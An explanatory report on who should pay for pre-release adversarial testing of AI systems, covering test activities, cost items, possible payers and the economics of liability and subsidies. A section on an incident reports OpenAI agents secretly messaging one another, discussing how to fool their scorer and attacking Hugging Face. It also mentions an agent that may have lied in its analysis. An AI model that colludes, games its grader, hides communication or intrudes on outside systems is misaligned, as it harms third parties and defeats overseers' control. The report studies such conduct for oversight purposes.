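# Who should pay for testing AI systems before release

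## What is being paid for, and the three questions a payment rule answers

Pre-deployment adversarial testing is the deliberate attempt, before a company releases an AI system, to make it cause harm, break its rules or reveal dangerous abilities. Practitioners usually call it red teaming, a term that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces from the military through cybersecurity to AI. Developers, the companies that train the models and want to release them, do some of this work with their own staff. They also bring in testers, meaning nonprofits, companies or government bodies outside the developer.

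Testing an AI system before release costs money for specialists' time, computing power and any delay to the release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that, for now, developers largely set the terms on which outsiders test their models, including who pays. A payment rule would take the decision about who pays out of private contracts. It might be a clause in a statute, a regulator's fee schedule or an agreement among companies, and whoever drafts it needs to know what the money buys.

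### What testers do

SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team tested several variants of the model. Some had the full protections of the commercial product, one had its biological filtering programs switched off, and one had no biological safeguards. The most important finding was that an early variant without the filters rarely refused requests from a test set about evading screening. The variants with full protections refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. SecureBio sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November. The test window is the time between a tester's first access and the date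 its findings are due, which for SecureBio was fifteen weekdays.

Four activities make up most such campaigns, and they overlap.

In expert probing, a specialist in a dangerous field tests the model by hand to find the limits of what it will do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two methods. In scenario-based probing, the expert seeks help with the known steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores what the model can do to further it. Both methods examine a narrow area in depth, and AISI usually ran each scenario only once.

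OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" differently, to mean only stress tests of particular safeguards, and treats expert probing as a separate exercise. For example, biology specialists probed GPT-5 by trying their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful, and scoring how much it would help a novice. A rule that used "red teaming" in OpenAI's sense would not cover that exercise.

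In automated attacks, software does the work of a human expert. In a typical loop, one program writes a hostile request, the model under test replies, another program grades the reply, and the first program tries again with a variation. Automated attacks are attractive because they scale, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). They can run continuously, while manual work needs skilled people, extensive planning and considerable time. But the more of the work software does, the more the testing looks like benchmarking, which means putting a standard set of questions to a model and scoring the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), notes this blurring and adds that manual work remains critical for finding new kinds of attack.

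Measuring dangerous abilities is a different job, because the tester wants to know what the model could do without its protections. AISI does some of this with written questions, which a language model grades against experts' marking schemes, and some with practical tasks, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. A harder practical task is Zero Energy, a practice version of a company network in which nobody has deliberately planted a way in. The model has to find a route and exploit it unaided. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the results do not describe the product the public gets, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs. A slower method is the uplift study, in which the tester compares how well people do a task using the AI system with how well they do it using existing tools such as internet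 search.

Attempts to defeat safeguards start from the protected product. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and may add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous material. A tester tries to get past both layers. One method is the jailbreak, a request worded so that the model ignores its rules. Another is prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Variants like the ones SecureBio received let a tester examine one layer at a time, such as the model's own refusals when the classifiers are off.

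A campaign need not include all of this. AISI planned to work in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days to run. If these found something worrying, one or two weeks of partly manual work would follow. The most serious cases would go on to several weeks of full expert red teaming, possibly with an uplift study. The payer gets a set of findings rather than a certificate, because AISI thought the science was too young for an outside tester to declare a system safe.

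### Quality checks and audits

Before release, developers also check the quality of a model, such as whether its answers are accurate or whether it handles health questions sensibly. These checks start from ordinary use, while adversarial testing starts from someone trying to make the system do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's properties and risks, covers both. It has sections on health answers and on hallucinations (confident falsehoods), and others on jailbreaks, prompt injection and outside evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, a tester that concentrates on deception. Most tests can be classified by whether they assume someone intends harm, but the categories can overlap, as in a mental health test that uses simulated adversarial users.

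An audit is broader than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor of an AI company might read governance records, interview staff, check how the company protects its models from theft, and examine systems that only its employees use. A test campaign covers one model or product, and its findings could be part of the evidence for an audit.

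In practice, the meanings of "audit" and "test" overlap. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, which is not far from a test. Journalists and officials also use "auditor" for outside safety checks generally. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), for example, reports that six companies have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. If a rule's drafters write "audit" when they mean "test", somebody will have to pay for much more work.

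### Who bears the cost, who chooses, who handles the money

The question of who pays for a test is usually three questions: who bears the cost, who chooses the tester, and who handles the money.

Whoever ends up poorer because a test took place bears its cost. A payment rule can set who is charged first, but not always who bears the cost in the end, since a developer that pays under the rule may recover part of the sum by raising its prices.

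Choosing a tester involves judging which organisations are competent and picking one of them for each evaluation. One body can do both, or the tasks can be split between two. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body approve the organisations and a separately governed fund administrator assign one to each evaluation. The companies being evaluated would supply the money but make neither decision.

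A developer can pay the tester directly. If the developer also hires the tester, the arrangement is called developer-pays. The money can instead pass through a third party. A developer might pay a regulator a user fee, a charge for reviewing its product that is owed whatever the outcome of the review. A government might impose a levy, a compulsory charge on every firm in the industry, set by a formula such as a share of revenue. Or several developers might pay into a pooled fund, and a body that none of them controls would use it to pay the testers.

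At Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three questions routinely have different answers. When the FCA has concerns about a firm, it can order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The regulator always sets the scope and the firm always bears the cost. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* page describes two ways to appoint the reviewer. In the first, the firm proposes a reviewer, the regulator approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract. In the second, the regulator picks the reviewer, sometimes after a tender, and signs the contract itself. It then charges the firm under a fee rule cited in the FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons*. In the financial year 2025/26, the FCA used the power 31 times. Firms appointed the reviewer in 26 of those cases and the regulator did so in 5. If AI testing followed the model of those 5 cases,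 the developer would bear the cost while a regulator chose and paid the tester.

Besides money, testers need access to the model and the computing power to run it. Developers sometimes supply both through API credits, which give free or discounted use of their models, in place of payment or alongside it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, but credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. A rule could therefore settle every question about money and still leave the tester dependent on the developer for access.

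### Five possible payers

The table covers only who pays. Each payer could be combined with more than one way of choosing the tester and of routing the money.

| Payer | How it could pay |
|---|---|
| Developer | The company that wants to release the model pays the tester directly, or pays a user fee, a levy or a contribution to a pooled fund. |
| State | Taxpayers fund a public testing body, or a government department buys tests from private testers. |
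| Insurers | A company that covers the developer against claims for harm pays for a test in order to price the risk. |
| Customers | Businesses and public agencies that use the model pay a surcharge, or commission a test together. |
| Donors | Foundations and individuals give grants to nonprofit testers. |

Lists of funding models, such as the one in an appendix by Brundage and colleagues, often include industry-wide levies and pools run by a regulator. These are ways of collecting money that would normally come from developers, so they don't add a sixth payer. Parties can also share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and Kalkar and colleagues include this arrangement among their models for AI.

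### An invented example

The following figures are invented to show the scale of the choices. Suppose a test campaign costs $3 million and lasts 20 business days. A large developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, and a small one has $50 million. Paying for one campaign would take 0.03 per cent of the large developer's annual revenue and 6 per cent of the small one's.

Suppose, in the same invented case, that a regulator picks the tester, pays it the $3 million, and bills the large developer for that amount. The developer bears the whole cost without choosing the tester or paying it directly. If the legislature funds the $3 million from taxes instead, the state bears the cost, and the same regulator can still pick the same tester and pay it the same sum. If the developer chooses and pays the tester itself, then recovers the $3 million from its insurer, the insurer bears the cost.

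The $3 million covers only the tester's bill. If the 20 business days delay the release, the developer also loses any profit it would have made in that time. This cost of delay falls on the developer first, no matter who pays the tester.

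## Adding up what a test costs and who pays for it now

The tester's bill in the invented example is $3 million. Such a bill covers use of the model, specialists' time, human comparison groups, new tests and secure access. Some of these items have public prices, but others have hardly any. One likely reason is that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

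### Using the model

Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Small tests are cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, on forty jobs in construction finance. Doing every job five times took about 9.9 million tokens of input and 0.3 million of output, which would cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Nearly all the tokens were input because the agent resends the growing record of its work to the model at every step. Unless the developer discounts repeated text, doubling the number of steps in a task therefore more than doubles its cost.

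Longer tasks make a test much more expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, where the agent works longer on each problem, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Testers usually run more than one pass. At $2,200 a pass, running five passes on each of five variants of a model, with different safeguards switched off, would cost $55,000.

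The tester's choices also affect the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 series of runs in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. A major cause was the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. A cap on usage spending could push testers towards cheap scaffolds, and a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is.

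Hard tasks take most of the money. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test in advanced mathematics, gave 341 tasks to nine models at a cost of $125,606, or about $41 per attempt. Failed attempts accounted for 62 per cent of the spending, and just over half of the total went on 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. Failed attempts are still useful in safety testing. A model's failure to carry out a cyberattack is evidence that it can't, but only if the tester gave it plenty of time and good tools.

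*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of using models fell. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost had stayed roughly level, but for some models the cost had climbed into the thousands of dollars. Payment rules should not rely on cheaper tokens to make testing cheaper.

### Specialists and comparison groups

Specialists' fees are harder to estimate, because reports on tests tend to describe what the experts did but not what they charged. How long they worked is easier to find. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra spanned fifteen weekdays. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, published a project with a narrower target in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and METR reported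 several new vulnerabilities.

A developer can also pay only for successful attacks, by offering a bounty to anyone who breaks a safeguard. Failed attempts then cost it only the staff time spent checking claims, but it can't know in advance how many bounties it will owe.

Uplift studies with human comparison groups add a different kind of labour cost, because the tester has to recruit and supervise participants and get specialists to grade the results. The number of participants largely determines the price. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of that number, so if 50 people are too few to distinguish a small uplift from none, a study twice as precise needs 200, and pay and grading cost roughly four times as much. The tester may be able to reuse the results of the group without AI for the next model if the tasks and the other tools available to participants have not changed.

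### New tests

Models now score so highly on many routine cybersecurity tests that testers learn little from the results, so harder tests are needed. The computing for this work can be cheap. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test for AI systems that research a question and write a report, used a model to help construct its 144 cases. The model calls cost $1,611, or about $11 a case. That figure excludes staff time and the material left unused when the team narrowed 240 topics to 48.

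Tests that rely on secret material cost far more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Each would lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it or details became public.

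One AI company dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws itself. That would save the purchase price, but it would mean letting a model under test probe other people's software.

Checking the tests costs money too. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Establishing whether a flaw can be exploited isn't always easy, so removing the impossible tasks would take skilled people. They were left in, which led OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat on them in July 2026.

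### Secure access

A tester with access to an unreleased model, or to one without its safeguards, has to protect that access from thieves. OpenAI requires strict security for the more sensitive forms of access. METR (2026) reports two security incidents in spring 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models on METR's allowance. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

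The thieves used about $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). METR was not paying for the usage, but a tester that buys its own credits could lose a fifth of the hypothetical budget this way, so its security costs should include spending limits and someone to watch the account.

Testers can avoid some of this by working at the developer's offices, where the developer protects the data. They then depend on the developer for time in the building and for whatever data it brings them.

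### The Hugging Face investigation

METR worked this way on an investigation that provides one of the few public figures for the cost of a large outside project. The investigation followed an incident and was not a pre-release test, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scoring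 worked.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse the episode, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
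- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for such investigations, but the agreement left out other questions in that proposal, such as whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how it arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

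Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood on contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly either, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

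METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, mostly because there was so much to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with large teams of sub-agents. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute to help. Pre-release testers often have less access. Some told Axios that they share a single access point with other testers and soon reach its limit.

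The agents made the work feasible in six days, but their analysis was poor. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". That criticism seems fair, since three people on site for six days provided only eighteen person-days for an incident with over a thousand participants.

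OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to the company, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledged that some of its judgement calls in drafting were influenced by its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in.

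The $400,000 works out at about $67,000 a day, or $22,000 per investigator for each day on site. Few specialists charge close to that. If AI agents also do much of the reading in future tests, a rule that covers testers' labour but not their AI usage could leave out the largest cost. But the $400,000 is the value of the credits, and the computing power presumably cost OpenAI less to supply. An outside payer, such as a foundation or a regulator, might have to pay the full price in cash unless the rule required developers to give a discount.

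### Who pays today

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results, but it reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Assessors who accept cash work under a developer-pays arrangement, while those who accept only subsidised model use need someone else to cover their salaries.

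Donors provide most of METR's funding. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens". Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI, and it also earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the money for its staff therefore came from private donors and, to some extent, taxpayers. The developer also covers part of the cost of testing when it provides free credits, though whether they weaken a tester's independence is a separate question.

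Donations to METR have grown a great deal. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic programme, which was METR's share of a $38 million grant for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. On 14 August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That would cover 23 campaigns at the invented price of $3 million. The total doesn't show how many campaigns METR could run, because the commitments may be spread over several years and METR also plans to spend the money on research, risk assessments and investigations of incidents.

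Taxpayers fund government testing bodies, including AISI and its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's legal and financial position is less settled. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, CAISI could still be short of money, because Congress would have to appropriate the funds separately. Neither body's total budget is a good guide to the price of a test, since both also do other work.

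### When money can replace access

Outside testers can't run some tests even with a generous budget. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills for that experiment. OpenAI ran it in-house and asked outsiders to review the method and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes.

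When a developer withholds access to protect secrets, whoever pays for the test might hope to make up for it with a bigger budget. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far that could work. They simulated an auditor as a small neural network, called a probe, that judges a model using information from it. They varied three resources: access, which ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers (the internal stages of its calculation); data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts; and compute, meaning the size of the probe. If less access with more data gives the same accuracy as more access with less data, an auditor can trade one for the other.

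In one case study on fairness, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained for the purpose. The auditor could do well without deep access. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the amount of data, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate.

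In another experiment, the probe had to detect a developer who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the switch was hard to spot. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and some of the hidden layers added more. Extra data helped up to about 100 queries per model but made little difference after that. If a tester suspects that a developer is substituting answers, a larger budget will not make up for seeing only the final predictions.

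The remaining case study is the closest to AI safety testing. The probe classified replies from four openly available language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, as lies or not. Without access to hidden layers, going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.17, to 0.90. That was still slightly worse than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer gave 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average, so a developer could have given the auditor most of the benefit by opening a single layer. But for one of the models, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers, and deeper layers kept improving the result.

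These results can't be used to set the rate at which a payment rule trades one resource for another. Two of the case studies used tiny models built for the experiment, and the language-model study used an existing benchmark. None involved jailbreaks or dangerous abilities. "Compute" meant the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, which has little to do with the cost of running thousands of agents. The trade-off charts also show the best of 64 runs at each setting. A real auditor would not be able to pick from so many runs, although Goyal and colleagues note that a better method might get more out of the same resources.

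The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often lowered it further. So if the tester doesn't know what form the deception will take, buying more of the same data would be a poor use of the test budget. Goyal and colleagues recommend specifying access, data and compute together for each purpose. A rule could apply this by requiring the tester to state how much of each it needs before anyone sets the price.

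### The invented $3 million, line by line

The budget below is invented, like the rest of the example. It covers a campaign of 20 business days that includes all the main activities.

| Item | Basis of the invented figure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 15 days at about $66,700 a day | $1,000,000 |
| Specialists | 25 people for 20 days at $1,600 a day | $800,000 |
| New tests | 4 unpublished software flaws at $75,000 each, plus $150,000 to write and check other tasks | $450,000 |
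| Secure access | Protected computers, security staff and monitoring of accounts | $300,000 |
| Human comparison groups | 100 participants at $1,500 each, plus $100,000 for supervision and grading | $250,000 |
| Bounties | 10 prizes of $10,000 for breaking safeguards | $100,000 |
| Reserve | Repeat tests if the developer changes the model | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,000,000** |

Only two of these figures are based on real prices. The daily rate for usage comes from METR's investigation and is a rough guide at best, because that money went mainly on reading records of past behaviour. The price of a software flaw is the middle of Canal's range. These two figures account for $1.3 million. The other $1.7 million rests on assumptions about pay, headcount and security, which a drafter with access to real contracts should replace first.

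The total depends on a few choices. If usage continued at the same rate on all 20 days, usage would cost $1.33 million and the campaign would cost $3.33 million. If each flaw cost $100,000, the budget would rise by another $100,000. A tester could save up to $450,000 on its next campaign by reusing the new tests, if the software makers had not fixed the flaws and the material had not leaked into the next model's training data.

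Free credits would cut the cash bill to $2 million, and the developer would cover the other $1 million in kind. In every case, the developer also has costs that are not on the tester's bill, such as staff time spent preparing model variants, assembling data and answering questions.

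## Choosing who should bear the cost

A developer deciding whether to spend $3 million on a test will compare the price with what the test would save the developer, but the test may save other people much more. Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that much of the harm from AI systems is likely to be of this kind. For example, biases in software that assesses defendants before trial are more likely to hurt the defendants than the agency that bought the software.

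### Why developers buy too little testing

Suppose a hypothetical new model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm after release. The developer would bear $10 million of that in lost business and repairs, and other people would bear $90 million. A $3 million test would find the flaw, and the developer could then fix it cheaply.

On average, the test saves the developer $1 million, which is 10 per cent of $10 million. It saves society as a whole, including the developer, $10 million. The test is worth doing because society gains $7 million after paying for it. But the developer would lose $2 million by paying for the test itself, so it won't do so voluntarily.

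Some developers pay for outside tests that no law requires. They may expect customers or governments to reward them for it, or their staff may care about harm to strangers. The argument implies that developers will test too little, though they will do some, and that their voluntary spending will favour tests for the harms that would cost them most.

Developers may also underestimate the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about a product's risks. The developer can release the product to everyone at once, or first to a limited group to learn how much harm it does. Without regulation, the developer makes the wrong choices about both testing and release because it does not take full account of the harm to others. The test in this model is a trial release to ordinary users, not adversarial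 testing, but a developer has the same reasons to do too little of either.

### Liability, mandates and subsidies

Liability law can close the gap by making the developer compensate the people it harms. If the developer in the example had to pay for all $100 million, the test would save the developer $10 million on average, so it would buy the test without being ordered to. Partial liability could be enough, because the test pays for itself once the developer bears 30 per cent of the harm. Liability also spares the regulator from working out which tests are worthwhile.

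However, a company can't pay out more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which lack the assets to cover their potential liabilities. If the flaw in the example instead had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the average harm would still be $10 million. But if the small developer could raise only $50 million before going bankrupt, it would expect to lose just $500,000 and would skip the test.

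Other harms are hard to attribute to anyone. If AI-generated material makes people trust online sources less, a court will struggle to decide which company owes how much to whom.

Liability also has less effect on an optimistic developer. A developer that puts the chance of the $100 million flaw at 2 per cent expects full liability to cost it $2 million, which is less than the price of the test. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on expected or actual harm fail for a similar reason. The regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs, so it can't adjust the tax to correct for them. In another model, Chen and colleagues find that liability rules for AI can't achieve full efficiency when research could reduce an extreme risk, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better.

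A legal mandate makes the developer pay for a test whether or not it thinks the test is worth the money. But the regulator then has to know which tests are worth their cost. If it ordered a $3 million test for a product where testing would prevent only $1 million of harm, it would waste $2 million. A developer that expected less than $3 million in profit from a release might also drop the product, even if the public would have gained from it. Guerreiro and colleagues leave fixed testing costs out of their main analysis but note that such costs would create a range of products that developers neither test nor release.

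A mandate also needs rules for what happens after the test, since a developer that must test but may release anyway can ignore a bad result. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient. Combining mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even with limits on what developers could pay, provided that testing was cheap. The 2026 version proposes that the regulator first decide whether a product can go straight to release or needs a trial, and then use the trial results to allow a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. A real regulator would still need a sound estimate of the risks, which is hard to produce.

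A government subsidy lowers the price of a test for the developer. The developer in the first example would buy the test if the government paid a little over $2 million of the bill. But officials can't see that the developer's own saving is $1 million, so they have to guess how much to offer. If they offer too little, the developer still won't buy the test, and if they offer too much, taxpayers pay for tests that developers would have bought anyway. A subsidy for the tester's bill also leaves the developer to cover the cost of delay.

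For a test of a single product, the best starting point seems to be to require the test and make the developer pay for it. Unlike taxpayers, the developer collects the profit from the release and can reduce the bill by building a product that needs less testing. Liability is a useful addition because it gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that the mandatory test does not cover.

### Testing a product and inventing a test

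The case for public funding is stronger when the money pays for a new test method. Suppose a method costs $5 million to develop and would be worth $1 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $10 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. The method is a public good because one tester can use it without leaving less for the others, and once it is public, nobody can easily charge for it. Trout describes the same problem in AI safety research generally, where the costs come up front and many of the benefits go to other companies.

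By the 1930s, manufacturers were paying Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing organisation, to test their products. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, UL set up a separate division in 1937 to research problems of general interest and gave away the resulting bulletins.

Several proposals would use public or charitable money to support AI testing and auditing. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming, and suggested research funding, prizes, datasets and computing power. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues for government and philanthropic funding of independent laboratories, which could test models and build public benchmarks and tools. Brundage and colleagues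 want AI companies, governments and philanthropists to share the cost of research meant to make more demanding audits possible.

Officials would not have to write the tests themselves. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four arrangements: the government develops the test, works with contractors, gives grants to outside organisations, or leaves the job to AI companies. They also warn that developing a test can be hard to separate from running it. An expert may invent an attack while running a test, and later testers will want to use it.

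A payment rule could reserve public money for work that other testers can reuse. Software for running and scoring a test usually qualifies, but an unpublished software flaw does not because it has to stay secret. In the invented budget, $300,000 of the $450,000 for new tests goes on such flaws, and the developer should pay for that part. The other $150,000, for writing and checking tasks, might qualify for public money if the tester could share the tasks without spoiling them.

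### Who pays in the end

Economists call the final distribution of a charge, after any price rises, its incidence. If both developers in the running example passed on the whole $3 million, a $20 subscription would cost about half a cent more at the large developer and $1.20 more at the small one. If the two products are similar, the small developer's customers can switch to the large one, so the small developer's owners would probably have to absorb most of the cost.

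The form of the charge can also affect what customers pay. A flat charge for each release is the same however many people use the model, so once the developer has decided to release it, the charge does not change the most profitable price. A charge on each unit of use makes every extra customer more expensive to serve, which gives the developer a reason to raise its prices.

It is reasonable to pass some of the cost of testing on to customers. They benefit from the product, and a price that includes testing is closer to what the product costs society.

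There is little evidence on how much of a testing charge AI developers would pass on, but they already pass on a good deal of liability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other model providers offer comparable terms. Several protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of bodily injury, discrimination or fraud. A business that pays damages to someone harmed by an AI system it used may therefore recover little from the developer. Large businesses can sometimes pass the loss on to their own customers, while small ones may have to absorb it. Lawmakers who want liability to make developers test will also have to look at these clauses.

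### Government crash tests

Car safety has one of the longest records of tests that someone other than the maker pays for. Since 1978 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has crash-tested new cars and published the results through its New Car Assessment Program. Carmakers separately certify that their vehicles meet the legal minimum standards. The programme has no pass mark, but it lets buyers compare cars, which gives carmakers a reason to exceed the minimum.

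*Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how NHTSA tested cars. NHTSA bought base models from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and had five contractors crash them. It used leased vehicles for a separate rollover test. In the 2004 financial year, NHTSA ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million, or roughly $64,000 a test.

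Average ratings rose over the years, and GAO concluded that the programme had helped to make cars safer. Because higher ratings could mean only that carmakers had learned to do well on the test, NHTSA compared its scores with deaths in 396 real head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts. It found that drivers of cars with better scores were less likely to die. This is good evidence that the test measured real differences in safety, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

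Other countries saw similar changes. According to the European Commission, European carmakers were at first very hostile to Euro NCAP, Europe's equivalent. The industry claimed the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. From July 1997 cars regularly did, and some manufacturers advertised their ratings. In Australia, Paine reports, the share of models on sale with five stars rose from zero in 2002 to an estimated 75 per cent in 2014.

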